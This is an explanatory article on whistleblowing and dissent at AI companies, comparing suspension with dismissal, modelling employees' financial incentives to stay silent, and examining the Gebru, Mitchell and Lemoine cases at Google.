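# Whistleblowing and internal dissent at AI developers: suspension, dismissal and the cost of silencing staff

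## What a company decides when an employee dissents

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. At AI developers, staff are usually best placed to do this. Researchers and engineers work with a model before customers or regulators see it, and much of what they learn (test results, near misses, arguments over whether a product was ready) stays inside the company. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), a study for policymakers who want to design a reporting programme for the AI industry, found that in at least 90% of its cases the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault.

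Internal dissent is an employee's open disagreement with the employer's decisions or products, whether or not the employee alleges wrongdoing. An engineer who tells a manager that a launch date is too early is dissenting but not whistleblowing. Reporting that the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run is whistleblowing, even if the report goes only to the legal department. Public disclosure means making information about the company available to the press or the public, rather than to a manager, regulator or outside evaluator. The information need not concern wrongdoing, so leaking a product plan is also public disclosure.

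Legal protection depends on these distinctions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as safeguards against retaliation, meaning punishment for a report or complaint, and ties them to reports of misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. A report that the law shields in this way is a protected disclosure. An employee who warns that a lawful product is dangerous may not have made one. In 2024, several current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter arguing for a "right to warn" about advanced AI.

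AI developers now let third-party evaluators, outside organisations such as the nonprofit METR, examine their models and safety practices, and staff have to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

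### The responses open to a company

A company that learns of an employee's dissent can respond in five main ways, and it may use several in sequence. One is to tolerate the dissent, leaving the employee in their job with their access intact, whether or not managers act on the objection. The company then continues to hear what the employee notices, but an employee who has already decided to leak can go on collecting material.

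Managers can instead order the employee to stop raising the matter on company channels, or not to discuss it with outsiders. Such an order is easy to give, and it changes any later dispute, because an employee who carries on has disobeyed an instruction and the company can punish the disobedience without mentioning the original complaint. Critics will call that a pretext, a stated reason for discipline that hides the real one. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it is, partly because company rules are so broad. For example, the *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, defines "cause" for dismissal to include unauthorised disclosure of confidential information and "material violation or willful disregard of any Company policy". That definition applies for the purposes of share awards, unless another agreement defines the term.

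A suspended employee is removed from work but remains under contract. At AI companies, suspension has usually meant paid administrative leave without access to company systems. Acas, Britain's public advisory service on workplace relations, treats suspension as a holding measure during an investigation and tells employers not to use it as discipline. It says employers should consider suspension only if they reasonably believe it would protect the investigation, the business, other staff or the person under investigation, and should first look for milder steps, such as moving the person to other work or withdrawing access to a single system. A company could meet that test if it had grounds to fear that a researcher would destroy evidence or copy sensitive files, but would struggle to if it only wanted the researcher to stop arguing. American companies have no duty to follow this advice, which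 is written for British employers.

A company can dismiss an employee who dissents. It can also buy the silence of an employee who is leaving, by offering severance pay or letting them keep some shares in return for a promise. The promise is often a non-disparagement clause, which bars them from criticising the company. The clause restricts more than a duty of confidentiality, which covers private facts the employee learned at work. It may prevent a former employee from giving even an opinion about events that newspapers have already reported.

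### Suspension and dismissal side by side

To an employee, the first day of a suspension can look much like a dismissal, because their laptop and badge stop working. The two differ mainly in what the employee still stands to lose.

| | Suspension | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Usually continues | Stops, apart from any severance |
| Unvested shares | Employee keeps the claim and may go on vesting | Employee normally loses them |
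| Access to information | Ends, with small exceptions | Ends |
| Confidentiality | Continues, along with other duties to the employer | Usually continues |
| Hope of return | Real at first, weaker with time | Close to none |

In Britain, a suspended person should keep receiving their wages and contractual benefits, such as a bonus, according to Acas' *Pay and holiday Suspension during a work investigation*. An employer that cuts them risks legal action even if the contract appears to allow it.

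For many AI staff, shares matter more than salary. Shares granted to an employee vest, or become theirs to keep, after a period of service. Under the standard agreement at Alphabet, Google's parent company, employees receive stock units, each of which turns into one share on a set date if they still work there. Someone whose employment ends for any reason except death forfeits all unvested units. Under the company's wider stock plan, an employee on leave that Alphabet has approved still counts as employed, and by default vesting pauses only while the leave is unpaid. Under that wording, vesting probably continues during a paid suspension, though the individual agreement makes this depend on a leave policy that the company can amend.

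At SpaceX, employees dismissed for cause also lose any stock options they may hold, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees who leave in the ordinary way normally have 60 days to use their vested options, meaning those they have already earned. Dismissal for cause cancels these options the same day, and the company decides "in its sole discretion" whether there was cause. A suspended employee can therefore still lose vested options.

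Suspension and dismissal are most alike in how they limit an employee's access to information. According to Acas, suspended staff do not usually have access to the workplace or work systems, although an employer may restore some of it, for example for an investigation meeting. Once the company cuts off access, what the employee can later reveal is largely limited to what they remember, any documents they still hold, and whatever colleagues tell them. Both measures also stop the employee from seeing what happens next, including whether the company fixes the problem, which can make a later public account less complete and easier to dispute.

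Duties of confidentiality usually outlast dismissal, because the employment contract or a separate agreement typically extends them and trade secrets law also applies. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists trade secrecy and copyright law among the potential obstacles to disclosure about AI systems. A suspended employee should also stay available for work, because the employer can end the suspension at any time, and Acas says employers commonly ask suspended staff not to discuss the investigation with colleagues. Dismissal ends these additional duties. Without a non-disparagement clause, a former employee can publicly call the company reckless, as long as they do not use its secrets to support the claim.

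A suspended employee's hope of returning depends only on what they expect the company to do. Acas warns that the longer a suspension lasts, the more likely it is to cause a breakdown in trust. An employee who expected to be back within a fortnight may well have lost that hope by the third month.

### What speaking out costs: an illustrative example

The amount a suspended employee risks by speaking out depends on how likely they think they are to return. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee has $2 million in unvested shares and that public disclosure would end any chance of going back to work. If they think silence gives them a 50% chance of returning and staying until the shares vest, speaking out puts an expected $1 million at risk (0.5 × $2 million). If they put the chance at 10%, the amount is $200,000. After dismissal, the unvested shares are lost either way, so the amount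 at risk is zero unless severance or any remaining shares still depend on silence.

The risk of a lawsuit comes on top, and it exists in both situations. In general form, the expected cost of speaking out is

C = (p − q) × V + S + r × L

where V is the value of the unvested shares, p the chance of keeping them by staying silent, and q the chance of keeping them after speaking (zero in the example). S is any payment that depends on silence, r the chance that the company sues, and L what a lawsuit would cost the employee. Take a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million. This adds $50,000 everywhere, so the totals become $1.05 million, $250,000 and $50,000. For the hopeful suspended employee the legal risk hardly registers beside the shares. For the dismissed one it is the whole of the cost. The 5% may well differ between the two, since a company can answer a suspended employee's disclosure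 with dismissal, while against a former employee a lawsuit is one of the few remedies left.

Two million dollars is a reasonable figure for this industry. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's average stock-based compensation for 2025 alone at $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) drew on Anthropic's final prospectus, which listed about 1.03 billion stock units that had not yet met their service condition on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, those units were worth about $85 billion, or about $16 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. The prospectus does not show how the units are distributed, and the typical employee may hold far less than the average. But for an employee with $16 million in units, even a 10% chance of returning to work is worth $1.6 million.

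The example makes simplifications that have opposing effects. If vesting continues during paid suspension, an employee has a reason to stay silent at least until the next vesting date, because $2 million that vests evenly over four years comes to about $42,000 a month. Speaking out after dismissal can also have a financial cost, since a former employee who kept vested shares loses money if a disclosure lowers their price. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes a similar point about current staff, who may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers when they all gain from a rise in the company's market value. SpaceX's board can also write terms into an award that let the company take back shares after misconduct.

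The calculation includes only what an employee loses by speaking out, and some people will accept that loss. It leaves out conscience, anger and the wish to work in the field again, and dismissal may well increase the anger.

### Restraint and signal

If this reasoning is right, suspension restrains only employees who expect to return. A company that suspends a dissenter but makes it obvious that dismissal will follow keeps paying a salary and gets little restraint in return. Acas advises employers to explain the reason for a suspension, make clear that nobody has reached a verdict, stay in touch and keep the suspension short. It gives this advice for the sake of fairness and the employee's health, but the same steps would also serve an employer concerned only with secrecy, because each helps the employee keep expecting to return.

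Dismissal immediately removes the restraint of having unvested shares to lose. To replace the $1 million in the example, the company would have to make severance or shares worth $1 million conditional on silence, which helps to explain why employers want exit agreements. If the company tolerates the dissent instead, an employee who sees a 95% chance of staying until $2 million in shares vest has an expected $1.9 million to lose by going public, more than any suspended colleague with the same shares. But that employee also keeps learning things they could later disclose. The company has to weigh the risk that a dismissed employee will speak out against the risk that a retained one will have more to disclose, and the balance depends on how much the employee already knows.

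Colleagues also watch how a company treats a dissenter, and some may fall silent as a result, which is known as a chilling effect. According to Chan, a letter from the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed warned that communications about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) also reported their claim that safety staff would become afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Colleagues learn to be careful with documents if they believe the company, or with their opinions if they believe the researchers.

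What frightened colleagues do next is less clear. Some will say nothing, so the company hears less about faults in its own products. Others may decide that internal reporting is the more dangerous route and go straight to a journalist. The punishment would then have led to the kind of public disclosure it was meant to prevent.

All of this is a hypothesis that can be tested against the cases at Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic between 2020 and 2026. If it is right, suspended employees will stay quiet while they still hope to return, and dismissed employees will speak soon afterwards unless money or a lawsuit holds them back. An employee who went public in the first days of a suspension, despite a good chance of returning, would count against it. So would a dismissed employee who kept silent despite having signed nothing and facing no threat of a lawsuit.

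## Google's AI ethics leaders, 2020 to 2021: a disputed resignation and a suspension

Between December 2020 and February 2021 Google removed both leaders of its Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers who studied the social harms of AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on racial and gender bias in facial analysis software, lost her job overnight on 2 December. Google suspended her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, on 19 January and dismissed her a month later. The two women had the same manager and the same grievance, so their cases allow a rough comparison of dismissal with suspension.

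### The paper and the order to withdraw it

The dispute began with a paper on large language models, which learn the patterns of language from huge volumes of text. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, decided in September 2020 to write about the ethics of such models. Mitchell, three other members of the team and a graduate student joined them.

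Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) eventually published the paper as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It contained no new experiments, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring. It drew on earlier research to make four main criticisms of large language models, which Information Age summarised at the time. Training the models takes a lot of energy and money, and the benefits go mostly to wealthy organisations. The training text, usually taken from the internet, may contain racism and sexism. Researchers put effort into systems that imitate language when they could be working on systems that understand it. And fluent machine-written text could spread misinformation on a large scale.

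Google's managers knew about the paper early. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, told Gebru in October that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The paper cleared Google's approval step before the authors submitted it to a conference, and they sent it to more than 30 people for comment, according to a talk by Bender (2022).

On Thursday 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, called Gebru into a video meeting and told her to withdraw the paper, or take the Google authors' names off it, by 27 November. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, received a document listing the objections and was told to read it to her but not to send it. By Gebru's account, which Simonite checked against her notes from the time, the document proposed no specific edits. According to the document, the paper was too bleak, and Google had engineered its own systems to avoid the problems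 described.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent Thanksgiving Day writing a six-page reply and sent it on the 27th, hoping for conversation "rather than just further orders". The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

### A resignation or a dismissal

Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to settle her team.

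The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* later printed it in full. Gebru told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She argued that diversity programmes achieved nothing because leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them, and said that about 14% of that year's hires in the organisation were women. She described the order to retract her paper as silencing, and suggested that readers consider outside pressure on the company, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of the US Congress. The email was internal dissent that included a complaint of unequal treatment.

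Kacholia replied the next night that Google would not meet the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". Her stated reason was that parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru wrote on Twitter that she had not resigned, and that she had asked for "simple conditions first" and said she would respond after her holiday. Dean told staff on 3 December that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that the company accepted "her decision to resign".

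Dismissal is a more accurate word than resignation for Gebru's exit on 2 December. Dean was right that she had raised the prospect of leaving, as Simonite also reports, but she had proposed a later date and a handover. Google chose an immediate date and justified it by her conduct, which an employer accepting a resignation does not need to do. In his message, Dean criticised the email to the list but did not give it as a reason for her exit.

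### Google's case for the review

Dean argued that Gebru and her co-authors had broken a rule that applied to everyone. He wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper, but they had shared theirs a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. A team from several departments later judged it below the company's standard because it discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored later research on making them more efficient, and raised bias but ignored recent work on reducing it. At a staff meeting in February, Dean said it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to a recording described in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021). He also pointed out that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her co-authors.

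A company can reasonably object to publishing under its name a figure it believes is wrong by that much. But authors normally correct such errors in revision, and Google's instruction was to retract the paper or remove the names. Gebru defended the citation, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, said the company had checked his own submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

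The complaint about notice is harder to dismiss because it is consistent with Bender's statement that the paper had cleared approval. Someone at Google could have approved the paper within a day. In that case, the two sides disagree about whether such a quick approval should have counted.

Google had also tightened its controls on research that year. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), by Dave and Dastin, revealed a "sensitive topics" review that, according to employees, began in June. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. In at least three cases it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. These requests make it more plausible that Gebru's managers objected to the paper's tone as well as its citations, although Simonite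 could not establish who decided to stop the paper or why. Google told him that managers had been guarded about their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company.

### Mitchell's suspension and dismissal

Mitchell had publicly defended Gebru, and in January she began collecting evidence. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google then cut off her access. Simonite dates this to 20 January, but Kahn (2021) reported that morning, in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, that Gebru had tweeted the news the day before. Gebru said Google had told Mitchell to expect "at least a few days" without access.

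Google said its systems had locked the account automatically after detecting that it had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". It dismissed her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company alleged several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. According to Gizmodo, Google said it had followed the recommendations of investigators and a review committee.

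Mitchell replied on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race & gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal. She gave a reason for taking the files but did not deny taking them, so she and Google may well have been describing the same act. Google had a stronger case against Mitchell than against Gebru because it could cite a security rule. Whether the rule was a pretext depends on what the files contained and how Google treated other managers who had copied their own email. Google addressed neither in its statements. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google suspended in 2022, later compared himself with Mitchell.

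The timing of the dismissal hurt Google in any case. Hours earlier, Dean had apologised to staff for how the company had handled Gebru's exit and announced that its inquiry was over.

### What became public, and when

If the reasoning about suspension and dismissal is right, we would expect Gebru to have spoken soon after 2 December and Mitchell to have stayed quiet while she still hoped to return.

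| Date | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | A complaint of "censorship and intimidation", without details | Gebru, still employed |
| 2 December | Her dismissal | Gebru |
| 3 December | The draft paper's contents | An unnamed source |
| 16 December | Her detailed account of the dispute | Gebru |
| 23 December | The "sensitive topics" review | Current and former employees |
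| 19 January 2021 | Mitchell's loss of access | Gebru |
| 5 February | A statement condemning Gebru's dismissal | Mitchell, suspended |
| 25 February | Lawyers' edits to another paper | An internal email seen by Reuters |

Gebru spoke out within hours of her dismissal, but she had already been willing to complain publicly while she still had her job. The dismissal probably freed her to say more, and it brought her a much larger audience.

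Google cut off Gebru's access, including to her work email, but this did little to contain the story. Platformer obtained her message, which by Dean's count had reached hundreds of people. VentureBeat had a copy of the draft paper the day after her dismissal, when dozens of people had already read it. Colleagues later disclosed details of the review procedure, so the dismissal evidently did not frighten everyone into silence in the first three months. The dismissal also gave Mitchell her reason for collecting the files that Google later punished her for moving.

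On 5 February, 17 days into her suspension, Mitchell shared on Twitter an email she had sent to Google's press office the day she lost access. Black Enterprise reproduced the post. In the email, she called Gebru's dismissal a "really, really, really terrible decision", blamed racism and sexism, and said that Gebru deserved an apology.

Mitchell published an opinion while suspended, without waiting for the investigation to end, which counts partly against the idea that suspension restrains people. But the few days Google had first mentioned were long past, and she may have thought her chances of returning were poor from the start, since Kahn wrote on the first morning that the lockout could be a prelude to dismissal. She also published no internal documents. It is not public how she rated her chances or how many unvested shares she had at stake.

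### Costs with a documented link to the cases

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship", according to MIT Technology Review. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Timnit Gebru* puts the eventual total at about 7,000, including some 2,700 employees. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask about its commitment to preventing harm from AI. VentureBeat reported that in March a group of employees cited both dismissals when they asked for stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

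Several people resigned and said why. David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at the company, left over the treatment of Gebru. Hanna (2022), in *On Racialized Tech Organizations and Complaint*, announced her departure from the Ethical AI team, citing both cases and criticising Google's culture. She joined the research institute that Gebru had founded, which AIWI says raised more than $3.7 million from foundations and other backers.

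Bengio's resignation is the best known, but its cause is less certain. He announced it on 6 April 2021, after about 14 years at Google, saying he was leaving to pursue other opportunities (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). His farewell email did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, according to The Daily Star's *High-ranking researcher resigns from Google AI team*. He had publicly supported Gebru, and Google had reorganised its responsible AI research in February, so it is reasonable to infer a connection, although his email did not state one.

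Academic organisations also distanced themselves from the company. Within a week of Gebru's dismissal, VentureBeat (2020) reported that some researchers were refusing to review Google's papers. FAccT, the conference that had accepted the disputed paper, suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021 little more than a week after Mitchell's dismissal. Its organisers told VentureBeat only that having Google as a sponsor would not serve the community's interests. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) ended their sponsorship arrangements and explicitly condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and a diversity recruiter, April Curley. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. None of this cost Google meaningful money, but the company lost standing among researchers it wanted to hire and work with. Dean acknowledged a "reputational hit" in May.

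### Changes to exits and research review

Google changed its procedures. CNN reported that Dean wrote in a memo of 19 February that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures and that the company would more than double the staff working on retention. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that senior executives' pay would depend partly on diversity goals and that Google would streamline its process for publishing research. The company did not release the inquiry's findings. Gebru tweeted that Google was now promising "some of the things I presumably got fired asking for", as quoted in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher*.

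At the February staff meeting Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". Another executive promised a risk questionnaire by mid-year and said most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that lawyers and product teams would get more say over research on sensitive or commercial subjects.

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in a different paper. According to his email, which Dastin and Dave saw, the lawyers had also removed references to Google's technology and a finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected inaccurate legal terms. Correcting legal terms could explain some of the edits, perhaps including the one about copyright,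 but not the change from "dangers" to "risks".

### What commentators inferred

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who then led an AI research institute at New York University, said the company had told anyone hoping to do critical research that "we're not going to tolerate it". Some Google researchers feared that the company would police their work more closely. These are reasons to suspect a chilling effect, but nobody measured how many papers researchers abandoned or how many warnings they withheld.

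The possible harm to users is just as hard to establish. Before the dispute, the Ethical AI team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" for an engineer, and its conversations with the product's engineers helped get the feature changed. A team that has lost its leaders may catch fewer such faults. But Google kept other teams working on responsible AI, and none of the accounts identifies a product that became worse because Gebru or Mitchell had gone. The dispute also didn't slow Google's use of language models, and in May 2021 the company announced a larger role for them in search.

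The paper reached far more people than its authors had expected. A version without Google's name appeared online in January 2021, and the conference published the paper in March. Mitchell said through her lawyer that Google had ordered the removal of her name, and the published paper lists "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors. The publisher's page has recorded more than 216,000 downloads of the paper, and an online index showed about 4,900 citations in April 2026. Bender told an audience in 2022 that they had probably heard of the paper from the news before reading it. The attempt to withdraw it almost certainly brought it more readers, though the chatbot boom that began later that year must account for many of the citations since.

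## Blake Lemoine at Google, 2022: suspended, then dismissed

Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, concluded that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, or able to feel. Google put him on paid leave on 6 June 2022 and dismissed him on 22 July, 46 days later. Almost every AI researcher who commented thought he was wrong about the chatbot. His case is a more direct test than Mitchell's of whether suspension restrains an employee, because he published an internal document five days into his leave and kept talking to reporters for weeks.

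The chatbot came from LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a system the public could not yet use. Lemoine was never on the team that built it. He told Futurism that a safety review in 2021 needed someone to check LaMDA for bias, and that his manager put him forward. In Mind Matters' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023), he described a test in which he had LaMDA complete a story about a man asking a bank for a loan, then changed the man's age or ethnicity and compared the endings. In an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he said he also asked the chatbot about religion, and "one day it told me it had a soul".

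### From the April document to the July dismissal

In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a document headed "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know" that presented a long conversation with LaMDA as evidence of sentience. It was more cautious than his later interviews. He and an unnamed collaborator wrote that they could not "answer that question definitively at this point" but that it deserved serious attention.

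Google reviewed Lemoine's claim and rejected it. Brian Gabriel, a spokesman, said a team including ethicists and technologists had told Lemoine the evidence did not support his claim, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald. Lemoine took the matter as high as Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, and wanted Google to seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He said human resources staff had repeatedly questioned his sanity and a vice-president had laughed at him. The company also suggested that he take mental health leave. By early June he had also gone to people outside the company.

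| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Lemoine sends the document to executives |
| By early June | Google has reviewed his claim and rejected it |
| Before 6 June | A lawyer and a Washington Post reporter each try the chatbot at his invitation |
| 2 June | He accuses Google of religious discrimination in a blog post |
| 5 June | He gives documents to a US senator's office |
| 6 June | Google puts him on paid leave, and he predicts his dismissal in a blog post |
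| 11 June | The Washington Post publishes its story, and he publishes the transcript |
| Rest of June | He gives interviews to other news outlets |
| 22 July | Google dismisses him |

*Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) cites a Wired interview in which Lemoine said LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, so he invited one to his house. He said Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began filing papers for LaMDA, but Google denied it. The date of the lawyer's visit is not public, but it must have come before Lemoine's leave began, because he lost access to LaMDA then.

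The blog post of 2 June was about Lemoine's own treatment. According to AI and Faith's *Has Google's LaMDA Created a Sentient AI?*, he had supported a colleague's complaint of caste discrimination at Google, and in the post he compared it with his own experience as a Christian from the American South. The documents he gave the senator's office three days later were meant to show that the company and its technology discriminated on religious grounds. Handing them over was whistleblowing, whereas the sentience claim was closer to internal dissent as long as he made it only to his managers.

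Lemoine's leave began before he published the transcript, although some reporters gave the opposite order. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, wrote that the leave followed publication, and so did Lodewick. NPR put the leave after both the transcript and the Post's story. CNN (2022) dated the post in which Lemoine announced his leave to 6 June, while AI and Faith and Pasanek, an English professor, dated the transcript to 11 June. The Post's story also came out on 11 June and already mentioned the leave. Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022) gave the correct order.

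Google had already suspended Lemoine when he published the transcript, so the leave cannot have been a punishment for publishing it.

### Google's reasons

Google's human resources department told Lemoine that he had violated the confidentiality policy. According to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022), Google also held against him that he had tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and had talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about allegedly unethical activities at the company.

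Google's dismissal statement addressed Lemoine's claims and his conduct separately. Hot Air's *Google fires engineer who called its AI sentient* (2022) quoted the first half, in which Google said that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that the company had found his claims "wholly unfounded" and "worked to clarify that with him for many months". Google described these discussions as part of its open culture. In the second half, quoted in Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic, after he claimed company’s AI system*, Google said he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies". The word "persistently" suggests that Google counted both the transcript and the earlier contacts as violations.

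The facts mostly support Google. It knew in April what Lemoine believed, and he was still at work in June. He did not deny sharing the material. In a tweet quoted by Dazed, he said Google might call it sharing proprietary property, but he called it "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers", a defence that works only if LaMDA counts as a coworker.

The timing is less favorable to Google, which suspended him one day after he gave documents to a senator's office and four days after he publicly accused it of discrimination. An employer might well act then to enforce a confidentiality rule, but it might also be retaliating for the complaint. The July statement did not mention religious discrimination. The process would also look less neutral if human resources staff did ask whether he had seen a psychiatrist. Guterl (2022) interviewed him for Newsweek and wrote in *How Blake Lemoine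 Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* that Lemoine "did not come across as someone who is disconnected from reality".

On the sentience claim alone, pretext seems unlikely. The discrimination complaint is harder to judge, because Google has not published its investigation.

### Forty-six days on leave

Lemoine expected to lose his job. In his post of 6 June he wrote that Google often used paid leave "in anticipation of firing someone", when it had made the decision but did not yet have its "legal ducks in a row". He predicted that Google would pay him for a few more weeks and then tell him its decision. He also told the Washington Post that he hoped to keep his job, as SiliconANGLE (2022) reported, but he could hope for that while thinking it unlikely. In the incentive example given earlier, an employee who sees little chance of returning has little reason to stay silent.

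His behaviour fits that reasoning but is weak evidence for it, because he seems to have cared less than most people about what happened to him. As a soldier he had protested against the Iraq war and gone to military prison. When Ruggiero (2023), in *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?*, asked him to compare the two episodes, Lemoine said he did not let "potential consequences" to himself stop him from doing what he thought right. He considered losing his job "a risk worth taking". He might therefore have published even if he had a good chance of going back.

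The leave also did not cause all of the disclosure. The Post's reporter wrote that she had tried LaMDA at Lemoine's invitation in early June, so the paper was already working on a story. The transcript had existed since April, but Lemoine published it on the day the Post's story appeared, which suggests that he timed it to the story. The leave may still have removed a last reason to hold it back.

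Suspension stopped Lemoine from demonstrating the chatbot. Before 6 June he could let a lawyer or a reporter talk to it, but afterwards he had only a transcript and his memory. This was a real restriction because his claim was about how the system behaved in conversation. Suspension did not keep him from the press, and during his leave he spoke to at least five news organisations: the Post, The New York Times, NPR, Wired and Futurism.

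The suspension itself also drew attention. Lemoine wrote in a post, quoted in City AM's *Google engineer put on paid leave after outing AI chatbot as ‘sentient’*, that Google was about to fire "yet another AI Ethicist". Kahn thought the affair might have received less attention if Google had not forced out Gebru and Mitchell. Their departures also affected how people saw Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher whom Google had dismissed that March. He said the company had censored his criticism of colleagues' work on chip design. Google said it had dismissed him for cause, and MIT Technology Review reported that he had harassed two of those colleagues. If Kahn is right, the earlier dismissals drew more attention to later ones, whatever their merits.

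### What Lemoine said after his dismissal

Lemoine announced his dismissal within hours, while recording a podcast with Kantrowitz (2022), the journalist who broke the news in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*. Lemoine told CNN he was consulting lawyers and could not comment.

The following year, Lemoine wrote in a Newsweek essay that he had leaked the conversations because the public was "not aware of just how advanced A.I. was getting", according to *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient* (Bove, 2023). By then Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and its erratic replies were making news. Lemoine, who had not tried it, said the episode felt less like vindication than like watching a train wreck he had predicted. He told Mind Matters that creating intelligent entities was "no longer a private decision".

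In April 2023 Lemoine told Futurism that Google had been close to releasing a chatbot in autumn 2022 but had dropped the plan, partly because of safety concerns he had raised. He also described a more advanced, unreleased system that combined language with images, sounds and Google's other services. These claims rest on his word. The dismissal did not end his disclosures, and since he presumably knew most of this while he was on leave, it may have made him freer with them.

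His view of the company also shifted. In June 2022 he wanted the public to know "just how irresponsible this corporation is being". He later told Futurism that Google was acting in what it believed was "a safe and responsible manner". Four months later, in the interview with Ruggiero, he again accused it of hiding how advanced the technology had become.

### How researchers received the claim

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient "nonsense on stilts". He argued that LaMDA predicted patterns of language from vast amounts of human writing, including dialogue, so it was no surprise that it could imitate a person talking about feelings. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and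 engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had reached Lemoine's conclusion.

A lay reader can see weaknesses in the transcript. LaMDA's output included a statement that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, which a model trained on human writing would produce. Lemoine replied that LaMDA considered its developers to be its friends and family, and that it had told him so when he asked. He also told Ruggiero that he had not asked leading questions, but in the published conversation he invited LaMDA to suggest topics that would "help convince people that you're sentient", which assumes that LaMDA was sentient.

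Lemoine said he had spent months trying to disprove his belief and had failed. He also told Mind Matters that whether someone accepts a machine as sentient depends largely on their religious beliefs, and that nothing he said could persuade a person who had ruled it out. If he was right, no internal review could have settled the dispute to his satisfaction.

Miles Brundage of OpenAI called the episode "a wake-up call" about how readily some people confuse intelligence with consciousness. Bender replied that companies like OpenAI encouraged the confusion, and Kahn pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted in February that large models "may be slightly conscious". CNN reported that Gebru and Mitchell said they had warned Google that people could come to believe its technology was sentient. Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, now believed it was.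 Gebru thought the debate distracted from the harm AI systems were already causing.

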